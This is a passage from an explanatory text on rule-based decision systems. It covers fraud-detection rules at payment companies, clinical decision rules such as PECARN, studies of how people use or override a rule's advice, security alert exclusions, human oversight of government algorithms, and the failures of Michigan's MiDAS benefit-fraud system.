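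A year earlier, the hand-made methods had done better than DC-1. In *Combining Data Mining and Machine Learning for Effective User Profiling*, Fawcett and Provost (1996) reported a cost of $3,303 for the hand-made methods and $5,442 for DC-1, and wrote that DC-1 performed "nearly as well as the best hand-tuned methods". In the 1997 abstract, they wrote that it performs better. They explain in a note in the later paper that some of the hand-made methods had been built on accounts that overlapped with the test data. Once they separated the two, the hand-made methods did worse. They call the decline slight, but the cost for these methods roughly doubled, while DC-1's hardly changed. The results from the two years are not exactly comparable, because the hand-made collection had also grown from seven methods to thirteen and the data had changed.

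In their 1996 paper, Fawcett and Provost call DC-1 "an initial prototype" and list work to do before deployment. Their test data held far more fraud than most companies would see, so they varied the share of fraudulent days between 1% and 25% to measure the effect. A detector with its threshold reset for each share always cost less than one tuned once at 20%, and the gap widened as the share moved away from 20%.

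### Counting money instead of errors

Two detectors in the table have the same accuracy, 85%, but their costs differ by $1,000. A missed two-minute call and a missed two-hour call count equally as errors in the accuracy figure.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 card payments, 200 are fraudulent, 40 of $1,000 each and 160 of $50 each. Checking a flagged payment costs $10 and always stops any fraud.

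| | No rules | Rule set A | Rule set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 frauds caught | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| $50 frauds caught | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 30 | 550 |
| Accuracy | 99.80% | 99.89% | 99.30% |
| Money lost to fraud | $48,000 | $42,000 | $17,000 |
| Cost of checks | $0 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| Total cost | $48,000 | $43,500 | $23,000 |

Judged by accuracy alone, rule set B is worse than having no rules. Rule set A has higher accuracy, precision (80% against 8%) and sensitivity (60% against 25%) than B, but it costs almost twice as much.

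A becomes the cheaper set if each false alarm also loses the company more than about $39 in customer goodwill, because B raises 520 more false alarms. Fawcett and Provost make a similar point about the high-usage detector, whose false alarms fall on the customers who spend most. The choice also depends on how many alerts investigators can check. B needs 600 checks, and investigators at the payment company Worldline handle 100 alerts a day, according to Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*.

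### How card payments combine rules, models and people

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers of control. The payment terminal and a set of blocking rules act within milliseconds, before the payment is authorised. Scoring rules and a statistical model then rate the payment almost immediately, and their scores can lead to the card being blocked to prevent further fraud. Investigators check the most suspicious remaining cases.

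Other companies run the model before the rules. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a retail bank system in which rules combine the model's score with business considerations and may send the customer an alert. If the customer does not respond, the alert goes to a specialist. Alerts that specialists have no time to review are dropped or added to a backlog.

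Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020), in *ARMS*, describe a similar arrangement at clients of Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. The hand-written rules can accept a payment, decline it or send it to an analyst. Each rule has a priority, and the matching rule with the highest priority decides, so the rules together work much like a rule list. Staff can switch a rule on or off at any time, while changing the model usually means redeploying it. They therefore naturally make quick fixes in the rules, and these fixes accumulate.

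### The cases nobody checks

Learning rules requires knowing which past payments were fraudulent, but companies find this out slowly and only for some payments. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one real system, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Blocking most of them took up to a week or ten days. To handle the delay, Carcillo and colleagues average two models, one trained on older payments with settled outcomes and one on recent alerts that investigators have checked.

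Waiting does not correct the bias in which payments get checked, because investigators check those that the current system rates as riskiest. If the system rates foreign payments as risky, investigators will check those and confirm foreign frauds, and the next set of rules will rate foreign payments as even riskier. Customers' complaints partly correct this, since a customer can dispute a payment that nobody flagged. But nobody disputes a payment that the system declined, so a wrong refusal can be mistaken for a prevented fraud indefinitely. At one merchant in the ARMS study, automatic refusals outnumbered confirmed frauds by about 14 to one. Aparício and colleagues left these refusals out when choosing rules, because rules trained on them would have copied the earlier system's decisions.

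Random checks help because the current rules don't influence which cases they cover. Checking a random sample of unflagged payments shows how much fraud the rules miss, and *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating fraud investigations, calls such sampling crucial for finding new patterns. But random checks take up investigators' time and rarely find fraud. About 0.2% of payments in Carcillo and colleagues' data were fraudulent. At that rate, if a team made five of its 100 daily checks at random, those five would find one fraud every 100 days on average. Carcillo and colleagues conclude that choosing all checks at random is impractical for any working system.

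A team can reduce the number of checks by sampling payments at different rates and correcting for this in the estimate. For example, it might check one in 50 payments with a middling score and one in 1,000 with a low score, then count each fraud it finds as 50 or 1,000 frauds when estimating the total. The estimate stays unbiased, and most of the checks go to payments that are more likely to be fraudulent.

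To measure wrong refusals, a company has to let some suspicious payments through. In *Patching the Blind Spots*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that eBay keeps a control group of payments that it approves whatever their score. Later disputes show which were fraudulent, so eBay needs no extra investigators, but it has to bear the losses from any fraud it lets through.

Qu and colleagues tried to update an experimental model trained only on approved payments. In the control group, even their most cautious update lowered sensitivity by 7.7 percentage points at equal precision, and a full retraining did not match the old model's precision at any cut-off they tried. Ordinary test data might have hidden this problem. Qu and colleagues blame the selection in the training data, which is plausible, but they did not test a correction for it, so other causes remain possible.

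### Spotting a rule that has aged

The most direct sign that a rule is ageing is a fall in its precision, but in a small sample precision can also fall by chance. Suppose a rule has been right 30% of the time and matches 50 payments with known outcomes in a week. Even if the rule is still as accurate as before, its precision that week will usually be anywhere between 17% and 43%. With 400 payments, the range narrows to about 26% to 34%. A team should therefore pool several weeks of data for a rule that seldom matches, and leave out the most recent days because many frauds from those days have not yet been reported.

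A real fall can also have two causes. Honest customers may have started to behave in a way that matches the rule, or fraudsters may have learned to avoid it. In the second case the rule is still useful, and the fraudsters may return once it is removed.

A rule's precision is a poor measure of what it adds to the other rules. Suppose rule A catches 70 frauds and rule B catches 60, but A also catches 58 of B's. Rule C catches only 15, but no other rule catches 12 of them. Removing C would lose 12 frauds and removing B only two, even though B catches four times as many as C. The effect of removing a rule also depends on how the rules interact. Switching off a rule that accepts payments lets lower-priority rules decide them, and switching off a rule that adds cards to a blacklist can make rules that use the blacklist ineffective.

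ARMS, a research prototype, replays past payments with different combinations of rules switched off. The user sets the goals, for example few rules and few alerts without much loss of sensitivity, and the program searches for the combination that best meets them. Aparício and colleagues tested it on six months of payments at two online merchants. At one, which had just under 200 rules, it removed about half while keeping at least 95% of the original sensitivity. At the other, which had between 77 and 90 rules, it removed about 80% while keeping the false-alarm rate low. Changing the rules' priorities did not improve the results at either merchant.

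Those numbers suggest that mature rule collections contain many unnecessary rules. However, the researchers work for the company that sells ARMS, and they tested it only on past payments. At the first merchant, ARMS could not evaluate the 79 rules that decline payments, because few of the refusals had been verified. The simplest search method, which adds one rule at a time, also failed to meet the required performance in some periods.

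Choosing a combination of rules by its past score again risks picking one that scored well by luck. Pande and Zeng (2026), in *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift*, studied this risk on artificial data, using the 385 possible combinations of up to four rules from a set of ten. With 1,500 validation cases and no drift, the combination that looked best missed its required precision or sensitivity on new data about 21% of the time. They then accepted a combination only if a cautious lower bound, corrected for all 385 candidates, met the requirement. None of the 1,962 accepted combinations fell short, but the method found an acceptable one in 61% of attempts, compared with 97.5% without the corrected bound. With 15,000 validation cases, it found one in 90% of attempts. The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the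 old ones, and in fraud they often stop doing so.

New rules should first run silently, as in intrusion detection, recording matches without blocking payments. This gives better evidence in fraud detection than on a network, because the payments go through and customers report many of the frauds themselves. A trial takes about a month, with two weeks to collect matches and ten days for most of the reports to arrive, and gives dated results for each rule. During the trial, fraud that a good rule would have stopped still goes through.

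Running a rule silently is also a good first step towards retiring it. While a rule declines payments, the team does not learn whether they were fraudulent. If the team lets through a random one in 20 of the payments the rule matches, disputes will show whether the fraud is still there. The team can then delete the rule, narrow it or switch it back on, and record why.

### Trials from 2026

Three recent studies test rules alongside a model in payment companies, though only one of them ran live.

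*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) automates the weekly cycle of adding and retiring rules in a research prototype developed at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A language model rates each payment from 1 to 5, and the system blocks those rated 4 or 5. Rules can override only borderline ratings, by blocking a payment rated 3 or releasing one rated 4. Each week, another language model suggests conditions, and an ordinary program combines them into rules and tests the rules on payments at least two weeks old.

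A new rule for blocking more payments is added only if the lower bound on its precision is at least 15% above the existing system's precision, counting only payments that the system would otherwise have let through. An old rule is removed only if its upper bound falls below the system's precision and it also fails its original test. Coinbase keeps the system's precision secret, but if it were 40%, a new rule tested on eight payments would need at least six correct to pass these bounds, while an old one would fail only with one correct or none. This keeps established rules from being removed after one bad week, but it also keeps mediocre ones. The bounds are fairly loose and do not correct for the thousands of candidate rules that the program can consider each week.

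In a replay of 16,140 payments over nine weeks, the rules raised sensitivity by 7.3 percentage points and precision by 5.4. Sensitivity measured by the share of fraudulent money caught rose by 19.3 points, so the rules mostly found expensive frauds. RIPPER produced a smaller gain with the same features and tests. The full system did better than a conventional model retrained monthly when both blocked exactly 982 payments, but the differences could all have been due to chance.

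In week eight of the replay, there was a burst of 206 small frauds. Their outcomes would have become available only after the replay ended, so the weekly rules could not learn from them. The language model that rated the payments still caught many of them by using each customer's recent history, while the retrained conventional model missed much of the burst. Updating rules more often does not help when an attack ends before anyone reports it, but comparing customers with their own past, as DC-1 did, may help.

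Qu and colleagues add rules on top of eBay's model without changing it, so switching the rules off restores the original scores exactly. They give language models a summary of which features the model relies on and use them to propose rules about the features it makes little use of. One rule looks for many failed payments to the same address within 14 days in certain groups of buyers, which may mean that thieves are testing stolen cards. Past data determine how far each rule raises the score.

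Qu and colleagues set up the rules on data from February 2026 and replayed the following seven months. At equal sensitivity, precision was 5.6 percentage points higher than the old model's (95% interval 4.3 to 7.1). The gain had not faded by September, but the old model was ageing too, so this does not show that the rules stayed as accurate as they were at the start. At lower cut-offs, which flag more payments, the rules made results slightly worse. The rules' scores on past data were also a poor guide to later performance. In the main experiment, the language model whose rules looked strongest in calibration later gave the weakest results. Qu and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary rule learner, and they have not deployed it.

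The payment company Ant International deployed *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a model whose score is turned into an intervention by predefined rules. From August 3 to October 14, the company compared it live with two other models under the same business policies. Each model could intervene in only 0.5% of cases, which made the comparison fairer because none could catch more fraud simply by stopping more customers. Staff monitored wrongly declined payments and could return to the earlier system. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their replay cannot show how fraudsters respond, which only a live trial can reveal.

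### Should the rules be public?

Companies keep their fraud rules secret so that fraudsters cannot work around them. Fawcett and Provost could not name all the features they used, and complained that secrecy about existing systems made comparison difficult. This secrecy continues today. Qu and colleagues disguise their feature names and withhold the old model's precision and sensitivity.

Secrecy also does harm outside research. A customer whose payments keep failing cannot point out that a rule is mistaken if she does not know it exists. The rule about transmitter number zero came to light because people who understood the data saw it, and such people may never see a rule that is shown only to its developers. Openness matters even more when a public body checks people for benefit fraud, because those people cannot go to another provider.

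How much a fraudster gains from reading a rule depends on the rule. A fixed limit is easy to avoid once known. A monitor that compares a customer's behaviour with her own habits is harder to avoid, since a thief with a stolen number does not know those habits. He can lower his risk by making very few calls, but then he steals less. Some rules work because people obey them, so publishing them does little harm. Chen and colleagues prove that a spammer cannot escape detection by changing one easily altered feature, which also limits what an opponent can do even with full knowledge of the rules.

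Fraudsters can also test a system with small payments and see which ones fail, so keeping a cut-off secret delays them, perhaps only for weeks. It makes more sense to keep exact cut-offs confidential while they are in use than to hide everything about the system. A company can publish the kinds of data it uses, its rate of wrong refusals and how to appeal, and show the full rules to an independent auditor. It can also publish retired rules, provided the current ones do not rely on nearly the same conditions.

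## What people do with a rule's advice

Doctors may ignore a good rule, follow it when it is wrong, or combine it with their own judgment in a way that cancels its advantage. In the study that produced PECARN's abdominal rule, doctors also recorded their own suspicion of a serious injury before seeing any scan, choosing between below 1%, 1 to 5%, 6 to 10%, 11 to 50% and above 50%. Mahajan and colleagues (2015) compared these estimates with the rule for 11,919 of the children, counting an estimate of 1% or more as a flag. REBEL EM's *PECARN Blunt Abdominal Trauma*, a summary for emergency doctors, gives the main results. The last two rows of the table apply them to 10,000 children, 1.7% of whom have an injury needing prompt treatment.

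| | Doctors' suspicion | PECARN rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82.8% | 97.0% |
| Specificity | 78.7% | 42.5% |
| Injuries missed | 29 | 5 |
| Uninjured children flagged | 2,097 | 5,653 |

The rule finds 24 more injuries and flags about 3,560 more uninjured children, or nearly 150 for each extra injury.

The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors. An injury counted as "missed" if the doctor had ticked "below 1%" for the child's risk, and all 35 of these children received treatment. The estimate was also reasonable for the group, since only 0.4% of its 9,252 children had such an injury. The rule's very-low-risk group had a rate of 0.1%, but the form gave doctors no option that low. Part of the difference in sensitivity therefore comes from the researchers' choice of cutoff. The rule was also tested on the children it was derived from, which favoured it. According to its protocol,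 *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children*, the later validation also recorded doctors' suspicion, which allows a fairer comparison.

Doctors did not act on their own estimates either. They scanned a third of the children whose risk they had put below 1%, and those scans made up more than half of the total.

The rule and the doctors mostly overlooked different children. The rule flagged 32 of the 35 injured children whom doctors had put below 1%, and doctors suspected an injury in three of the six whom the rule missed. What a hospital gains depends on how it combines the two:

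- If doctors scan every child whom either the rule or their own suspicion flags, they miss three of the 203 injuries, but the specificity is at most 42.5%.
- If they scan only children flagged by both, they miss 38, three more than with suspicion alone.

Doctors can easily adopt the second policy by accident. The rule can only clear children, so doctors fall back on their own judgment for those it flags. If they then scan only the children they already suspected of having an injury, they are following the second policy. This saves scans, but the rule cannot help them find injuries they would have overlooked. To benefit from the rule's sensitivity, they have to examine flagged children further, even those they didn't suspect, perhaps with blood tests, an ultrasound or a few hours of observation. However, these results were calculated from the doctors' and the rule's separate answers, and nobody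 has tested what the doctors would do if they were given the rule's result.

### The dispute over readability

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop the stroke list, argued in 2019 that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read rather than black boxes with separate explanations. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, so a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong. She also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate when the data are meaningful measurements, as in most hospital records.

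The philosopher Alex John London replied to this kind of argument in the same year by comparing models to medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to do so because they had good evidence that it worked. On this view, a hospital should ask how well a model performed in careful tests. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly argued in 2021 that current methods for explaining a black box cannot show whether a particular decision is right, and that thorough validation protects patients better.

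Rudin and London both distrust explanations added to a model afterwards. They disagree about what to do when the best readable model is less accurate than an unreadable one, and about how much protection reading a model provides. The pneumonia project supports Rudin, because testing on held-out patients would never have exposed the asthma rule. But the project's oxygen rule supports London, because the researchers could read it and still printed it as an ordinary example.

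Healthcare practitioners differ in how much they value explanations. Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, cite research in which some groups of practitioners cared more about robust evidence of benefit to patients than about explanations. They also warn that practitioners may trust a wrong prediction if its explanation seems satisfactory.

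Two kinds of experiment would help settle the matter, because readability could be useful both before and after a model goes into use. In the first, teams would review models with known faults that held-out tests do not reveal. If teams with readable models found many more of the faults, the result would support Rudin's view. In the second, clinicians would receive identical advice, some of it wrong, with or without the rule that produced it, while a third group used a more accurate black box. If the clinicians who saw the rule corrected enough errors to make up for its lower accuracy, readability would justify that loss of accuracy in clinical use. Most existing experiments resemble the second kind but lack the black-box group, and most use laypeople.

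### Can people catch a readable model's mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known early experiments, four online studies with 3,800 participants in total. The model predicted apartment prices in New York from a weighted sum of either two or eight features, not from a set of rules. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. All of them saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

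People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. An invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms tested whether people would catch the model's errors. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Contrary to what most people would expect, those who could see the weights corrected the price less than those who could not. The published statistics imply a modest difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, and about a third in the second, with 750.

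The likely cause is information overload. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared for participants who saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual. People also corrected the model better in the third experiment, in which they had to estimate each price before seeing the model, but this is weaker evidence because it compares separate experiments. Both results suggest that people can use a readable model if something first makes them look at the case.

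Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, obtained more encouraging results with a research prototype. This neural network first detects features a person can check, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird, and then predicts from those features alone. In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people classified birds as one of two sparrow species. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

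| Who decides | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone (fixed by the design) | 80% | 80% |
| People alone | 76% | 73% |
| People who see the model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| People who also see the detected features | 83% | 82% |
| People who can also change the features | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the model's features did slightly better than either the model or people working alone, although Bogani and colleagues did not test the small lead over the model. The lead was small because people also rejected some of the model's correct answers. Out of 100 emails, the model got 20 wrong. People who saw its features got about 14 of those right but rejected its correct answer on about 11 of the other 80, a net gain of three. People who saw only the model's answer got 11 of the 20 right.

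That difference, 68% against 55% on the emails the model got wrong, is the best evidence here that readability helps people catch errors. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and there was no significant gain of this kind for birds. About a third of the people who could change the features never did. Those who did change them on the bird task resisted the model's errors a little better, but they may simply have been more careful.

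A fuller explanation can also make things worse. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters labelled material with various kinds of help from an AI model. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments together had a little under half the odds of answering correctly that unaided raters had. Those who saw only its overall judgment did not do significantly worse than unaided raters. The results may differ from those of the phishing experiment because of what people could check. Anyone can look for a striped chest in a photograph, but a well-argued chain of reasoning can persuade readers without giving them anything to check. If so, short rules with visible conditions, such as "no abdominal tenderness", should be among the safer kinds of explanation, but these experiments did not test them.

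Rules have a weakness when people use them from memory. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict the answers of neural networks that judged wines or mushrooms. Some learned from a decision tree extracted from the network, some from weights, and some from both. People predicted the network's answers less accurately when they had to recall the tree than when they could read it, but weights did not show the same drop. Weights helped more with wine, and the tree helped more with mushrooms, whose features combine in less regular ways. A hospital that adopts a rule with seven conditions should therefore put it on the form or screen rather than rely on an hour's training.

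### Overrides in hospitals

A person overrides a rule when they act against its advice. Hospitals have counted overrides for years in prescribing software, where mostly hand-written rules warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of these deployed systems and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of the warnings (95% interval 73.0 to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

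The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many irrelevant alerts start ignoring all of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit, so that doctors also dismiss the occasional alert that would have prevented harm. But a high override rate does not prove alert fatigue. As *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out, an override may also reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. Inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, and only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

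A high override rate does not necessarily mean that doctors dismiss alerts indiscriminately. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a more selective alert, deployed for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts, with rates of 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. Alert fatigue might explain the higher rate, but overrides also varied with patients' histories. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had received such painkillers before, and only 4% for the rest. Many of them probably reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug. Their overrides therefore do not seem indiscriminate, though they may not have been safe, since a drug can do slow damage without obvious symptoms.

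*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined how to measure alert fatigue, and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues propose a better sign of fatigue, a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. For the painkiller alert, the yearly override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, so there is no sign of a steady decline, although the figures do not show which responses were appropriate.

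If doctors dismiss every kind of alert equally often, the hospital should send fewer alerts. If they mainly dismiss one kind because they underestimate its danger, sending fewer of those alerts would make matters worse, and stating the danger clearly would help more.

### Alarms that security teams silence

Security teams face the same problem with far more alarms. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite measurements from one security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks. It received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or between two and 13 a day, came from real attacks. Another 49% were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason, so more accurate matching would not have removed them.

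Surveys give different figures for the share of alerts that go uninvestigated, and most of their sponsors sell a remedy. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a survey in which an average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to handle them, who investigated 37%. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports another in which 72% were investigated. The surveys may use different definitions of "investigate". In the first, each person would have to investigate about 229 alerts a day, or one every two minutes in an eight-hour shift, which is enough time to close an alert but seldom enough to find out what caused it.

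Even with more time, analysts may make the right decision for the wrong reason. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security centre six sets of real alarms from their own systems and asked whether each was a true or false alarm, and why. The analysts' decisions were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain well. The gap is large, though the study was small and covered only one centre.

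Wrong explanations do lasting damage when a team acts on them. An analyst who decides that a harmless program keeps triggering a rule can add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alarm for that program. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced such changes over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of hand-written detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later, and exclusions lasted just as long in rules that were the collection's only protection against a particular attack technique.

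One of these rules looks for programs that read the part of Windows memory where passwords are kept. In November 2021, a maintainer added a program to the rule's list of exclusions and changed nothing else in the file. Each such edit is quick and usually sensible, but removing it later requires someone to remember what it was for. The risk also depends on how the maintainer writes the exclusion. An attacker needs special privileges to put a file in a protected system folder, but if the exclusion gives only a file name, the attacker can use that name. About 64% of the exclusions based on file paths were of a kind that an attacker without special privileges could exploit.

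An exclusion is in effect a permanent override, because an analyst who writes one dismisses both the current alarm and every future case that matches the exclusion.

### Is human oversight a safeguard at all?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argues that these policies rely on an ability most people do not have. Research on automation describes two common failures, known together as automation bias or over-reliance. People fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or they follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. London police using live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Training and explicit instructions to check do not reliably prevent these failures.

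People who override an algorithm often choose the wrong cases. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green therefore rejects the idea that frequent overrides show people are in control. He argues that if an algorithm is poor enough to need frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

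Green's second objection is that an agency can praise an algorithm for outperforming people, then blame the person in charge of the final decision when something goes wrong. That person usually had no say in the algorithm's design. Green proposes requiring agencies first to justify using the algorithm, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and then to obtain public review and approval.

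*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers a partial reply by setting out four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, enough self-control to act on one's own judgment, and intentions that fit the role. At least one of these was probably missing in many of the failures Green describes. An analyst with two minutes for each alert has formal power but lacks the knowledge, and one whose manager counts closed alerts has a reason not to look further. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that several people or organisations can share the task, and judges oversight by whether it reduces harm, including harm that people cause by intervening.

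There is also some evidence that these failures are not inevitable. In an evaluation that Green himself cites, staff overrode many of the errors made by a child-protection tool in Pennsylvania. He also cites Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as evidence that transparency makes people worse at correcting a model, but in their experiments a simple note about unusual cases removed most of that disadvantage. Green's demand for evidence is still justified, because a list of conditions does not show that any particular hospital or agency meets them. His proposal is also compatible with shared oversight, since he uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgment at the moment of a single decision.

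### What workable oversight needs

Analysts first need enough time to investigate alerts, because the other requirements don't help without it. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a sponsored paper, calculates that giving 4,500 daily alerts ten minutes each would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. By the same arithmetic, seven analysts can handle at most 336 alerts in an eight-hour day, so a team of that size should adjust its rules until they raise no more than that. It should also track the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls the uninvestigated rate. Otherwise, a backlog makes the rules look better than they are, because nobody marks an unread alert as false.

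The person also needs information that the rule lacks. Someone who sees only the rule's conditions can check them for mistakes but has little other basis for disagreeing. A doctor examining a child after a fall may know that the story does not fit the bruises, and a bank's investigator can telephone the customer. It is worth asking for the person's own estimate before showing the rule's advice, at least in serious cases, and having the software flag cases unlike those the rule was learned from. Both ideas come from experiments on apartment prices, so a hospital should test them on its own staff.

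People must be able to override a rule in practice. A short written reason should be enough, as it was in the Canadian C-Spine trial. Few people will override a rule at three in the morning if they need a senior colleague's signature. They must also feel safe following the rule's advice. A doctor who expects blame for any missed injury, but none for an unnecessary scan, will keep scanning children whom the rule clears.

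Written reasons are useful only if somebody can check them. The most common reasons in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review were ones like "Will monitor", which reveal little about why the doctor disagreed. "Took ibuprofen for a month last year without problems" is better, because a pharmacist can confirm it and the hospital can consider adding it to the rule as a condition. Given how often Moosmann and colleagues' analysts misidentified the cause of an alarm, a second person should confirm the reason before it becomes a standing exclusion. Each exclusion should also have an owner and lapse on a set date unless someone renews it.

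Most organisations that review decisions made with a rule's advice review only the overrides, so they miss the cases where the person accepted wrong advice. For example, if a rule advises on 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them, the review misses any of the 100 errors that people accepted.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 870 | 60 | 930 |
| Overridden | 30 | 40 | 70 |

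Staff overrides raised accuracy from 90% to 91%, but staff also accepted 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations. A reviewer who checks only the overrides will miss those errors and, finding that 40 of the 70 overrides were justified, may conclude that oversight is working. Checking a random tenth of the accepted cases would uncover about six of the errors, enough to show that there is a problem and perhaps what the errors have in common. The people who use the rule are well placed to do these checks, yet Evans and colleagues reviewed 32 frameworks and found no suggestion in any of them to involve practitioners in monitoring a system after its introduction.

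The reviewer needs to know how each case turned out, which may mean telephoning families, as the PECARN researchers did. If both kinds of error are equally serious, overriding does more good than harm only when more than half of the overrides are right. For a rule that identifies injured children who don't need a scan, a much lower share is enough, because finding one injury the rule missed can justify many unnecessary scans. A hospital should set that share before looking at the results, and change the rule or the way staff use it if the overrides fall short.

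## Records, explanations and legal duties

People often challenge a decision months or years later, when the rules may have changed and the staff who wrote them may have left. An outsider needs the version of the rules in force that day, the values the program used and the conditions that matched to reconstruct the decision. Judging it also requires knowing how often the rule that fired is wrong, who approved it and whether anyone overrode it.

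The record below covers an invented decision in a city that uses an induced rule list to choose which housing-benefit claims to check.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Claim 20418 selected for an income check, 14 October 2026 |
| Rule version | 3.2, in use since 1 September 2026 |
| Origin | Induced with RIPPER (program, settings and random seed saved); one cut-off edited by hand |
| Training data | 18,400 claims from January 2024 to December 2025, copied on 30 June 2026 |
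| Values used | Employer reports €1,310 a month; claimant declared €840 eight months ago |
| Conditions that matched | Rule 4: reported income at least €400 above declared income (difference €470), and declaration over six months old. Rules 1 to 3 did not match |
| Coverage of rule 4 | 212 of 6,100 held-out claims (3.5%) |
| Error rate of rule 4 | 81 of those 212 claims were correct (38%; 95% interval 32 to 45%) |
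| Edits and approval | Analyst raised the cut-off from €250 to €400 on 10 August because holiday pay kept triggering the rule; head of benefits approved version 3.2 on 25 August, after the test on held-out claims |
| Override | Caseworker cancelled the check on 15 October because a payslip showed €450 of one-off back pay; a second caseworker confirmed this |

Anyone with this record and the saved rules can rerun the decision and should get the same result. The city has to store the values themselves, because the payroll register may hold a corrected figure by the time someone checks. For a rule list, the city also has to record that the earlier rules did not match. For a rule set, it has to record every rule that matched and how the program chose between them.

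The error rate is for rule 4 alone. A rule list that is right 80% of the time overall can contain a rule that is right half the time, and the overall figure is of little use to a claimant selected by that rule.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. For almost two years, it could make a fraud finding without staff looking at the case. Fully automatic findings ended in August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

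When the agency later reviewed its own decisions, it found that 93% of more than 20,000 fully automatic findings were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). Dale (2023), the agency's director, repeated that figure in a letter to the state's Auditor General. The automatic findings therefore had a precision of about 7%. Precision does not measure how much real fraud the system missed.

Staff had played some part in about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. Human involvement may have prevented some errors, or these cases may have been easier, but nearly half the reviewed findings were still wrong.

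In 72% of those reversals, the original decision had relied on averaged quarterly wages. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging spreads the $6,000 over the whole quarter, so the claimant seems to have earned about $460 in each week on benefits and hidden it.

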